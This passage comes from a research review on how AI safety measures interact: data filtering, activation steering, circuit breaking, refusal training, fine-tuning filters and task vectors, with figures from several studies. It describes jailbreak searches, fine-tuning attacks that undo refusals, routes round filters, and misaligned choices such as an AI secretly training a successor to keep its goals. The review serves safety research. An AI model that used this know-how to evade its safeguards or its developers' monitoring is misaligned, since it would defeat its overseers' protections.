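Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how a model stores features, such as whether a passage is toxic. A common theory is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A model has more features than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and some overlap. If the directions for toxicity and an unrelated feature have a cosine similarity of 0.8, moving the activations one unit along the toxicity direction also moves them 0.8 units along the other. The larger this overlap, the more steering one feature unintentionally changes the other.

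They call the overlap entanglement and define it for feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other features j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. They then tested how it depends on the amount of data, using a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 features. Even the most even arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions has an entanglement of about 0.43, and the features in the trained models averaged about 0.8. Features that were rare in the data were more entangled than the rest. As Li and colleagues added examples, the entanglement of the rare features fell towards the average.

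On this account, a model trained on clean text rarely needs to represent toxicity, so its toxicity feature shares a direction with more common features. Adding toxic text to the training data gives the toxicity feature a more distinct direction, which later safety measures can use.

Results from the 1B models support part of this account. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head to separate toxic from non-toxic text, using 8,960 examples. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in a model with 25% toxic data. The difference is small, but steering uses only the 30 best of the model's 384 heads, and the toxic-data model had more heads with unusually high accuracy.

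Probe accuracy is not the same as entanglement, however, and the loss figures only partly fit the account. Weak steering raised both models' loss by 0.03 but removed 33 points of toxicity from the toxic-data model and 5 from the clean one, which fits the account. Under strong steering, the toxic-data model's loss rose more than twice as much as the clean model's and its toxicity fell about twice as much, so it no longer had an advantage in toxicity removed per unit of added loss.

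Steering may also have worked better simply because it moved the model away from the style of 4chan posts. These posts differ from filtered web pages in style and subject as well as in toxicity, so a model trained on both may learn to tell forum posts from web pages. Training on toxic text from many sources, mixed with harmless text in the same styles, would help separate the two explanations.

Li and colleagues also tested resistance to attack, using an automated search for prompts that would get harmful answers to 200 requests. Without steering, the breach rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the toxic-data model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. The ranking again reversed, with an interaction term of +9.5 points, but the differences between the two models are small enough to be due to chance.

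### When positive examples leave filtering little to do

Filtering can also lose most of its value without doing any harm. Training data contain many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and a model playing the role of an AI assistant may imitate them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies in models with 6.9 billion weights. One was to filter out most text about AI, using a keyword list that flagged about 9% of the data. The other was to add synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well.

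The baseline came from Deep Ignorance, an earlier project on filtering out dangerous knowledge. Each model answered thousands of questions by choosing between two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users intend, such as secretly training a successor to keep the AI's own goals. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time.

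Tice and colleagues also put every model through the same post-training, which combined supervised fine-tuning with preference training and included examples of refusals. The eight resulting systems cover every combination of filtering, positive documents and post-training. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on questions drawn from articles about AI safety.

| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
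|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Unfiltered, with positive documents | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Filtered, with positive documents | 4.2% | 15.6% |

Before post-training, filtering lowers the misaligned share by 13.8 points in the model without positive documents and by 5.0 points in the model with them. The interaction term is 4.2 − 30.9 − 9.2 + 44.7 = +8.8 points. This indicates substitution, since the positive documents leave little misaligned behaviour for filtering to remove. In relative terms, filtering still cuts the misaligned share by 54% with positive documents, compared with 31% without them, so the two measures together reduce misalignment more than Bliss independence predicts.

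The positive documents described the same kinds of situations as these questions, which might have exaggerated their effect. Tice and colleagues therefore held back another 1,503 textbook-based questions and generated no documents for them. On these questions, filtering removed 17.9 points when used alone and 1.9 points when combined with positive documents, so the two measures substituted for each other even more strongly.

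Post-training further reduces the benefit of filtering. Without positive documents, the benefit falls from 13.8 points to 4.1. With them, filtering appears to do slight harm, raising the rate from 13.2% to 15.6%. The evidence for this harm is weak, because the increase is only slightly larger than the uncertainty from rewording the questions. When the model received any of the three system prompts tested, filtering instead lowered the rate by 2 to 3 points.

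The prompt also affects how much post-training substitutes for filtering. The figures in the last column come from a test without a system prompt, whereas the prompts for the earlier stage told the model that it was an AI. When Tice and colleagues gave the post-trained models a similar instruction, filtering alone still lowered the rate by 9.6 points, from 41.0% to 31.4%. The drop in filtering's effect from 13.8 points to 4.1 is therefore partly due to the change in prompts.

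Post-training produced a clearer reversal, lowering the rate by 9.8 points in the unfiltered model but raising it by 4.0 and 11.4 points in the two models with positive documents. Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to the fact that the positive documents dealt with deception and the pursuit of power, while the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity. Post-training may therefore have weakened what the models had learned about deception and power without teaching anything to replace it. A system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless brought the rates back to 9.3% and 7.3%.

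Tice and colleagues conclude that once positive documents are present, filtering adds too little benefit to justify its complexity or the risk of removing useful text. Their evidence supports this for a model's choices in simple scenarios. Positive examples of behaviour cannot make a model forget technical information, and Tice and colleagues note that filtering may still be necessary for other purposes, such as keeping a model from learning how developers monitor its reasoning.

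### Evidence from larger models

No one appears to have directly replicated the toxic-data result on a larger model. The closest test is in another part of *Alignment Pretraining*, where Tice and colleagues added documents about AI systems that behave badly, either throughout training or only near the end.

| When the negative documents were added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
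| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout training | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| During roughly the last tenth | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| In a short final stage | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Leaving out the documents included throughout training lowers the misaligned share by 6.1 points before post-training but raises it by 8.0 points afterwards. The interaction term is 34.9 − 44.7 − 26.9 + 50.8 = +14.1 points. The pattern is the same as with toxic data, although this model is almost seven times as large, and Tice and colleagues suggest that it may have the same explanation. On the held-back questions, the two models were level before post-training, but the model with negative documents also did better afterwards, by 10.2 points.

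Leaving out the documents added late lowers the rate both before and after post-training, so the effect does not reverse, but it shrinks from more than 20 points to about 10. A model may need to see unwanted behaviour early to form a representation that later training can use. However, there were also about ten times as many early documents as late ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

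The reversal might also reflect something peculiar to one training run. Each condition was run only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. The model with negative documents throughout became less misaligned early in the last tenth of its training, while it was still receiving those documents. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their set-up and could not explain the drop in misalignment.

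In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) give some independent support for the idea that models benefit from learning about harmful content. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words). All the harmful text in their data came in modified form from an earlier project, Safety Pretraining. Some passages explained why the content was dangerous, some had been turned into conversations with refusals, and some were labelled as potentially unsafe. The models received this material from the start, after spending the first 20% or 60% of training on safe text, or never.

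Before any later training, the models that saw only safe text were the least safe under ordinary text generation. Introducing the modified material earlier also made it easier for a probe to separate safe from harmful text. These results fit the explanation that filtering removes a useful distinction between the two. They do not show that filtering is worse than leaving the original text in place, because none of the four schedules included the harmful text unmodified.

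The best time to start training on the modified material depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary generation, the safest models started receiving it after 20% or 60% of training. Sam and colleagues also tested a method that considers several continuations at once and drops those likely to lead to the unsafe label, and with this method starting from the beginning was safest. Moving the start from 20% of training to the beginning therefore made the model less safe with ordinary generation but safer with the second method, so the effect of this training data choice reversed sign depending on how the model generated text.

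*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that filtering and rewriting control only what content a model learns from. It proposes a related method, inserting regular reflections on safety into the pretraining text. Such methods aim to keep the information that a passage is harmful, which deleting the passage would remove.

### When filtering makes refusal training easier

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject without first knowing it, contrary to what the toxic-data result might suggest. Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and compared three ways of removing it.

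- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier marks as medical.
- Token removal keeps the document but replaces each medical token with a placeholder, and does not train the model to predict the missing token.
- Loss masking leaves the medical tokens visible as context but does not train the model to predict them.

Token removal had by far the strongest effect on knowledge. Among the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, those trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Those trained with document filtering did as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

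Rathi and Radford then taught the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, and tested them on new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

| Filtering method | Refusals on medical questions | Refusals on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
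| Document filtering | Only slightly above its own rate on ordinary questions | Nearly as high as on medical questions |

Token removal made refusal training more effective, but after document filtering, the model could not limit its refusals to medical questions. Measuring the refusal rate only on medical questions would not have revealed this failure.

These are refusal rates, not harmful-output rates. When a model without medical knowledge fails to refuse, it may give a harmless answer or a confident but false one. One of the filtered models, for example, described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. On a dangerous subject, a false answer may be less harmful than a correct one, but a developer would still want the model to decline, so refusal training remains useful even where filtering has removed the knowledge.

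### A missing subject and a missing sense of toxicity

Rathi and Radford attribute the difference from the toxicity results to what each kind of filtering removes. After token removal, a model has rarely seen words such as the names of drugs and diseases, so to learn which questions to refuse, it only has to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic remarks mostly use words that also occur in harmless text, so filtering out the remarks does not make the words unfamiliar. To recognise such a remark, the model must have learned what the words mean together, and filtering removes the examples that would teach this.

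In probe tests of this explanation, the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as the unfiltered model, and the remaining gap closed as the models grew. But the filtered models were worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Both results would be expected if filtering had made all of medicine a single unfamiliar subject.

The explanation also suggests why document filtering worked badly. Many documents that are not mainly medical contain medical words, and a filter that keeps or removes whole documents leaves these words in, which makes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar words less clear. Rathi and Radford did not test this directly, and document filtering also differs from token removal by leaving more knowledge in place.

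Other evidence suggests that models represent toxicity differently from factual knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that a method of the kind used to erase dangerous knowledge from finished models worked poorly on toxicity, and attributes this to toxicity being spread across many layers. It also cites earlier work in which preference training left a model's internal components for toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass them. Preference training therefore relies partly on the model's existing representation of toxicity, which clean data may weaken.

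The two sets of results have different implications for refusal training after filtering. If developers remove a subject with its own vocabulary, a simple refusal rule will probably be easy to teach. Teaching the model to refuse some questions within that subject and answer others will probably be harder, because the filtered model has little basis for telling them apart. For a quality that depends on context, such as toxicity, developers need to test whether filtering has weakened the later measure.

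Rathi and Radford's result comes from one subject and one type of refusal training. Dangerous biology shares much more vocabulary with ordinary biology than medicine shares with, say, philosophy. If a filter keeps ordinary biology in the training data, the model may have fewer unfamiliar words by which to recognize a dangerous request, so filtering could help refusal training less.

### Differences that appear only after further training

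In the experiments described so far, a developer could see that the models differed before applying the later measure. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a case where the usual tests showed almost no difference. They made six copies of a partly trained 1B model and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, followed by the same preference training for general helpfulness.

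After supervised fine-tuning, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Preference training then reduced refusals of harmful requests, as training for helpfulness often does. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on ordinary web text just before fine-tuning, and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety text, although the second copy had started slightly lower.

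The safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, along with criticism or corrections of them. Web text selected by a different quality filter gave no protection, and text about how AI should behave generally gave none either, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. In this experiment too, harmful material with an explanation of what was wrong with it improved later safety more than a cleaner selection of ordinary text did.

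The order of the data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, preference training lowered the refusal rate by 25.2 points in the copy that saw the safety text last and by 44.2 points in the copy that saw it first. When they replaced preference training with training to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 6.1 points in the safety-last copy and 16.9 points in the safety-first copy.

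The protection shrank as the amount of safety text fell relative to the previous training data. It was 9.1 points when the safety text was about 1% as large as that data, 3.0 points at 0.1% (within the variation between runs), and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. A developer would therefore need much more safety text to get the same effect in a fully trained model. The protected copy also refused more harmless requests, and the two copies' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as scored by a classifier. Lu and colleagues therefore describe the effect as a broad tendency to keep refusing rather than better judgement about which requests are harmful.

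A developer who measured the effect of the safety text only after supervised fine-tuning would have found nothing and might have dropped it.

### When earlier training weakens a filter

Filtering can also come after a model's initial training. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model may filter the customers' data first, because a small number of harmful examples can undo refusal training. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses the model itself to score each example.

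1. The filter calculates how training on the example would change the model's weights.
2. It calculates which changes to the weights would make the model more likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "I", as in "I cannot", than with "Sure".
3. If the two changes point in opposite directions, the example gets a high score for harmfulness, and the filter removes the examples with the highest scores.

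Hu and colleagues tested GradShield on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already had refusal training, using 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. Fine-tuning without a filter raised the breach rate from 4% to 98%. With GradShield, the rate was 1%. They also tested examples that weaken refusals without being obviously harmful. The breach rate was then 75% without a filter, 53% with a filter based only on the examples' content, and 1% with GradShield.

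The filter works only if the scoring model still has its refusal training. To test this, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the scoring model by different amounts before using it, in one series on ordinary data alone and in the other on both ordinary and harmful data. They had each version filter the same mixed dataset, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on what was left. The copies stayed safe when the scoring model had been fine-tuned only on ordinary data, but became highly harmful when its fine-tuning had included harmful data.

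Because the fresh copies all began with intact refusal training, the damage must have come from the examples that the filter let through. The compromised model no longer gave clearly different scores to harmful and harmless examples. In this system, refusal training therefore both makes the model decline harmful requests and gives the filter a standard for judging new data. If an attacker weakens it, refusals and filtering can fail together, and an estimate based on testing the filter with an uncompromised model would be far too optimistic.

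Hu and colleagues designed GradShield to preserve a model's refusal training, not to repair a model that has already lost it. This matters when a customer fine-tunes a model several times. If some harmful examples get through in the first round, the updated model may be worse at catching them in the second. The company could keep using the original model for scoring, but its scores would become less accurate as the customer's model moved away from it. A separate content filter does not depend on the customer's model, but in the test with less obvious examples it missed much of what GradShield caught.

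## When two measures block different routes to the same harm

Two measures have complementary coverage when each blocks a route to harm that the other leaves open. Either measure alone may do little to stop someone who can choose between the routes, but the two together may do a great deal. Refusals and GradShield, by contrast, can fail together because both depend on the same refusal training.

### An example with two routes

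Suppose a model can provide dangerous technical information either by recalling it from its training data or by working from a passage that the user pastes into the prompt. In this invented example, each route succeeds on 80% of harmful requests when open and on 10% when a measure blocks it. The table gives the harmful-output rate for different ways of choosing the route.

| Route used | Neither blocked | Recall blocked | Passage blocked | Both blocked | Interaction term |
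|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recall | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 |
| Always the passage | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Each for half the requests | 80% | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
| Whichever works better | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% | −70 points |
| Both, counting any success | 96% | 82% | 82% | 19% | −49 points |

If testers always use the same route, the measure that blocks it removes 70 points and the other does nothing, so the effects add exactly. They also add if the testers fix the mix of routes in advance. But if people switch to whichever route still works, neither measure has any effect alone, and the two together remove 70 points. Trying both routes on every request gives a similar result (the last row assumes the routes succeed independently).

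Each measure has no effect alone but a large effect alongside the other, so no order-preserving change of scale can remove the −70-point interaction. The pattern is the same as in Cordell's example of a disease that requires a certain allele at each of two loci, except that here the combination gives protection instead of causing illness.

Two filters that only block cannot have a negative interaction term on a fixed set of prompts with one attempt each, but here people change their prompts in response to the measures.

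The size of the interaction depends on the weaker route. Let R1 and R2 be the success rates of the open routes, and b1 and b2 their rates when blocked. If both blocked rates are below both open rates, someone who picks the better route succeeds at these rates:

- max(R1, R2) with neither measure
- R2 with the first route blocked
- R1 with the second route blocked
- max(b1, b2) with both blocked.

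The interaction term simplifies to max(b1, b2) − min(R1, R2). If the pasted passage worked on only 20% of requests, the term would be 10 − 20 = −10 points. Blocking recall alone would then lower the rate from 80% to 20%, and adding the other measure would lower it by only 10 more points.

### Stored knowledge and supplied passages

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied two measures that block different routes to the same harm. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers of these models cannot rely on runtime filters or recall the copies. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on unfiltered text and some on text without material about biological threats. They then applied a second measure, circuit breaking, to some models of each kind.

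The filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 technical terms, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents during the last stage of training and restored some.

Circuit breaking is fine-tuning that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content. It trains small sets of extra weights at several layers to keep the activations for harmless text unchanged and turn those for harmful text at right angles to their original direction. This turn is meant to stop later layers from easily using the information the activations carried. One variant adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to resist it.

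The main test used multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. A lower score is safer, and a model that guesses scores about 25%. In one format the model saw all four answers, and in the other the testers checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the alternatives.

*deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the research group EleutherAI's release page for the models, lists exact scores for every combination. The unfiltered model without circuit breaking scored 42.97% when the answers were visible and 36.34% when they were hidden. The table shows the results for the stricter filter.

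| Answers | Type of circuit breaking | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Plain | 35.37% | 29.49% | 25.00% | +3.11 |
| Visible | With adversarial training | 35.37% | 27.42% | 27.76% | +7.94 |
| Hidden | Plain | 24.44% | 29.09% | 26.12% | +8.93 |
| Hidden | With adversarial training | 24.44% | 24.44% | 23.98% | +11.44 |

The additive predictions are all below 25%, so the interaction terms would be positive even if every pair had reduced the model to guessing.

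In two of the four rows, combining the two measures worked no better than using one of them alone. With visible answers, adding the filter to the adversarial variant left the score almost unchanged. With hidden answers, adding plain circuit breaking to the filter raised the score from 24.44% to 26.12%. The milder filter gave similar results. With hidden answers, the score was 26.77% with or without plain circuit breaking. With visible answers, adding the milder filter to the adversarial variant raised the score from 27.42% to 29.95%. Each format had only about a thousand questions, so chance could explain differences of this size.

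Combining the stricter filter with plain circuit breaking gave the clearest gain, lowering the score with visible answers to exactly 25%. However, general ability also fell the most in this model. It scored 48.03% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 55.75% for the unprotected model, 55.90% with filtering alone and 50.50% with circuit breaking alone.

Other tests showed that the two measures work differently, although a developer who used only these questions could reasonably conclude that they were largely redundant. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary and almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. Filtering had removed the stored knowledge but not the ability to use information in the prompt. The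 filtered models with circuit breaking still did poorly when the prompt contained the answer.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, weakened circuit breaking more than it weakened filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of papers about the filtered subject, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, reports that the model with circuit breaking returned to the unprotected model's level after a little of this training.

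| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Near chance with hidden answers | Near chance in its adversarial variant | Often no better than one member |
| Sample questions and answers in the prompt | Some protection | More protection | Strong protection |
| Passage containing the answer | Very little protection | Not in the published comparison | Strong protection |
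| Ordinary fine-tuning | Protection lasts | Protection soon fades | Not in the published comparison |
| Fine-tuning on the filtered subject | Partial protection lasts | Protection soon fades | At most slightly better than filtering |
| Direct changes to activations | Better with hidden answers | Better with visible answers | Better than filtering alone |

No combination of measures held when the testers used several routes at once.

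The passage test is the best evidence that the two measures complement each other, but the published comparison leaves out circuit breaking without filtering, so the interaction term is unknown. Filtering did so little on this test that circuit breaking probably provided most of the pair's protection. The case for using both comes from comparing results across tests, since circuit breaking protects when the model is given the passage and filtering still protects after ordinary fine-tuning.

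Adding a measure to filtering did not always help. O'Brien and colleagues also mixed false information about biological threats into the filtered training data, expecting this to reduce the models' knowledge further. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores. They suspect that biology-themed text helped the models guess the answers.

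### How much longer filtering lasts

Other experiments also found that filtering outlasts measures applied to a finished model, though by varying amounts. Rathi and Radford compared their medical filters with RMU, a method that tries to erase a subject from a trained model by pushing the relevant activations towards a random direction. They then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted that text as well as an unfiltered model did. Their largest models needed 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking and 13 times as much after token removal. The advantage over RMU grew with model size.

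O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering had a more than tenfold advantage over circuit breaking, even though they filtered whole documents. Their models were larger, and they measured question answering instead of text prediction, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

*DETER* (2026) describes a way to strengthen filtering against this kind of fine-tuning by actively suppressing learning about the subject during pretraining, to counter what the model can still pick up from data that the filter misses. At every model size tested, filtering with suppression offered more than twice as much resistance as filtering alone. This strengthens protection on a route that filtering already covers, but does not address the problem of supplied passages. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available, but recommends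 combining it with others because a search tool can supply what the filter removed.

### Three-way interactions

In the two-route example, the interaction term is 0 when the route is fixed and −70 points when people choose it. The interaction between the two measures therefore depends on a third factor, whether people can choose the route. This dependence is called a three-way interaction. In other cases, the third factor can be another safety measure, a type of attack or a later round of training.

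To calculate it, let the third digit after Y show whether the third factor is present. The interaction between the two measures is then

I0 = Y110 − Y100 − Y010 + Y000 without the third factor, and

I1 = Y111 − Y101 − Y011 + Y001 with it.

The three-way interaction is I1 − I0, which in the example is −70 − 0 = −70 points. Measuring it requires testing all eight combinations. A developer who tests only the four without the third factor cannot detect it.

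### Protection that appears only after later fine-tuning

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that later training can reveal the value of an earlier measure. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on either ordinary web data or a modified version containing the explanations, refusals and labels that Sam and colleagues later reused. Before any further training, the breach rate was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the safety-pretrained model.

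Both kinds of model then received instruction tuning that included refusals. Maini and colleagues report that all the models had breach rates near zero afterwards. A developer who stopped testing there would have seen little reason to modify the pretraining data.

Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no harmful content, then nearly quadrupled the standard model's breach rate to 38.8%, which implies a rate of about 10% beforehand. The safety-pretrained model's rate barely rose. The full safety method, which also uses the labels to avoid unsafe continuations while generating text, finished at 8.4%.

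Before fine-tuning on mathematics, safety tuning could replace most of the benefit of safety pretraining. After that fine-tuning, safety pretraining and the modified way of generating text together lowered the safety-tuned model's breach rate by about 30 points. This suggests a three-way interaction between pretraining, safety tuning and later fine-tuning. Calculating it would also require models fine-tuned on mathematics after pretraining without any safety tuning, and the reported results do not include them.

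The gap might have widened only because the two models started at different distances from zero. Going from 10% to 38.8% multiplies the standard model's odds of a breach by almost six. The same factor would raise the rate of a model that started at 1% to only about 5%. The gap between the two models would then grow from 9 points to more than 30, even though safety pretraining and fine-tuning on mathematics did not interact on the log-odds scale. The result therefore does not establish that safety pretraining made refusals harder to remove. The wider gap still matters to a developer whose customers will fine-tune the model, whatever its cause.

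Maini and colleagues also tested whether the labels had to be present during pretraining. The breach rate after the mathematics training was about 8% when they used labels throughout pretraining and about 30% when they introduced them only during instruction tuning.

### What a sequence of additions leaves out

Maini and colleagues trained a series of models to see which parts of the modified data mattered. They trained the first on raw web text and the second only on text they had scored 0 on a scale from 0 (safest) to 5. For each later model, they added another kind of data to this safest subset, first rewritten versions of moderately harmful text, then refusals based on the most harmful text, and finally "moral education" articles that explain why such behaviour is wrong. All the rates in the table were measured after the mathematics fine-tuning.

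| Training data | Breach rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Safest subset only | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Rephrased text added | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

Training on only the safest text made the model less safe than training on the raw data, as in the toxicity experiments on clean data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training text, but less well against tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which do not depend on particular facts.

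Moral education reduced the breach rate by 5.1 points, the smallest reduction of the three additions, although Maini and colleagues say it brought the largest gain. The breach rate was lowest after moral education was added, but it was added last, so the 5.1 points measure only its effect with the other two in place. Three additions to the safest subset can form eight combinations, and the sequence covers four. It does not include moral education alone, refusals alone, or either pair that includes moral education.

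The order in which a developer adds safety measures can change how much credit each one gets. In the earlier example, refusal training appears to remove 18 points and the output filter 6 if the developer adds refusal training first. If the filter comes first, each appears to remove 12. The total is 24 points either way, and only a factorial design would show that the credit depends on the order.

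Moral education may help more on its own than the sequence suggests. Maini and colleagues produced the moral education articles by rewriting their refusal dialogues, so when they added the articles, the model already had much of the same material as dialogues. The sequence also never adds refusals to the raw data, so it cannot show whether discarding the less safe text still does harm once the refusals are present.

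### Choosing the test

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to two models from *Safety Pretraining* and tested them on 250 harmful requests. They describe one only as filtered, but its name indicates that its data also included rephrased text, refusals and labels. The names also suggest that the two models may have been fine-tuned differently, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of pretraining. The table gives breach scores from 0 to 1 for plain circuit breaking.

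| Test | Neither | Safety pretraining | Circuit breaking | Both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.16 |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| After fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.38 | −0.14 |

On ordinary requests, either measure is enough alone, so the other looks redundant. With harmful examples in the prompt, the pair does better than the additive prediction. The three-way interaction between the two measures and the change from ordinary requests to prompts with harmful examples is −0.27 − 0.16 = −0.43. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, neither measure does much alone. The pair does somewhat better but still protects poorly, with a score of 0.38.

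How two measures interact can depend as much on the variant of a measure as on the test. With harmful examples in the prompt, the adversarial variant of circuit breaking scored 0.09 on the standard model and 0.70 on the safety-pretrained one. The interaction term for this variant and safety pretraining is +0.43, but a developer who had tested only plain circuit breaking would have expected a negative term.

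The best version of a single measure can also change with the test. Sam and colleagues varied when safety pretraining began and found the clearest differences between their models after fine-tuning on mathematics. When the models generated text with a method that avoided the unsafe label, an early start was no longer best once an automated search optimised the prompts against each model. Starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining was then significantly better. The models that started safety pretraining later were also trained on less safety data, so timing may not be the only cause.

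Two measures look redundant when either can handle every case in the test, and complementary when the test includes conditions that defeat only one of them. Averaging over several tests can hide this. In the two-route example, the interaction is zero when averaged over the routes, but −70 points when calculated from the worse route for each system. The worst case is the better guide if people can find out which route works, while the average is appropriate if the mix of requests is fixed.

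The routes a test should include depend on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so a test without fine-tuning omits a route that is certain to be available. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can control fine-tuning, and it may want the model to use supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter sensitive knowledge out of the model and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it. Circuit breaking would hinder those users. Restricting access to the database would provide some of the same protection, although other users could still paste in their own passages.

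## When separate fine-tuning changes can be added inside one model

A developer can fine-tune one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and another copy to write better code, then add both sets of weight changes to the original model. This saves a joint round of training, but nobody has trained the combined model as a whole. Although the weight changes add exactly, their effects on the model's behaviour may not, because a language model's output does not change in proportion to its weights.

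### Task vectors

A task vector is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base).

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights gives a vector with one entry for every weight. Adding the whole vector to the base model gives the fine-tuned model, adding half of it gives a model midway between the two, and subtracting it moves the base model in the opposite direction. A developer can also add several vectors at once if they all come from the same base model.

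*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and used subtraction to make GPT-2 Large, an early language model, less toxic. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on highly toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting vector from the original model cut the share to 0.8% and barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments instead cut the share only to 1.8%. A random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered. According to *Task Vector Bases* (2025), researchers have since also used subtraction to reduce social bias and false statements.

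Ilharco and colleagues tested addition on eight image classification tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and satellite photographs. A model with two task vectors added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. The best model with all eight kept 91.2%.

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard explained that addition works when each vector affects only the inputs of its own task, a condition they call weight disentanglement. The merged model then behaves as if it contained only A's vector on an input for task A, and like the base model on an input that belongs to no task. For an input that belongs to A, Y11 equals Y10 and Y01 equals Y00, so the interaction term is zero on every scale.

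The image tasks come fairly close to meeting this condition because they use different inputs, such as satellite photographs and traffic signs. A refusal vector and a coding vector don't meet it, because a request for malicious code belongs to both tasks. Two safety measures against the same harm also violate the condition, because they are designed to act on the same inputs. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) studies ways to construct vectors that come closer to meeting it. The effects of two vectors can also add on an input that both affect, if the changes are small enough.

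### Why small changes add and larger ones interact

Let f(x; θ) be some output of the model for prompt x, such as the log-odds of a harmful answer. A developer adds vector A at strength α and vector B at strength β. Expanding the output around the base weights θ₀ gives

f(x; θ₀ + αA + βB) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + α g·A + β g·B + ½α² AᵀHA + ½β² BᵀHB + αβ AᵀHB.

Here g is the slope of the output with respect to the weights, and H is its curvature, or how the slope changes as the weights change. Terms that contain only α also appear when A is alone, and terms that contain only β appear when B is alone. They all cancel when the developer calculates the interaction term, which leaves

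interaction ≈ αβ AᵀHB.

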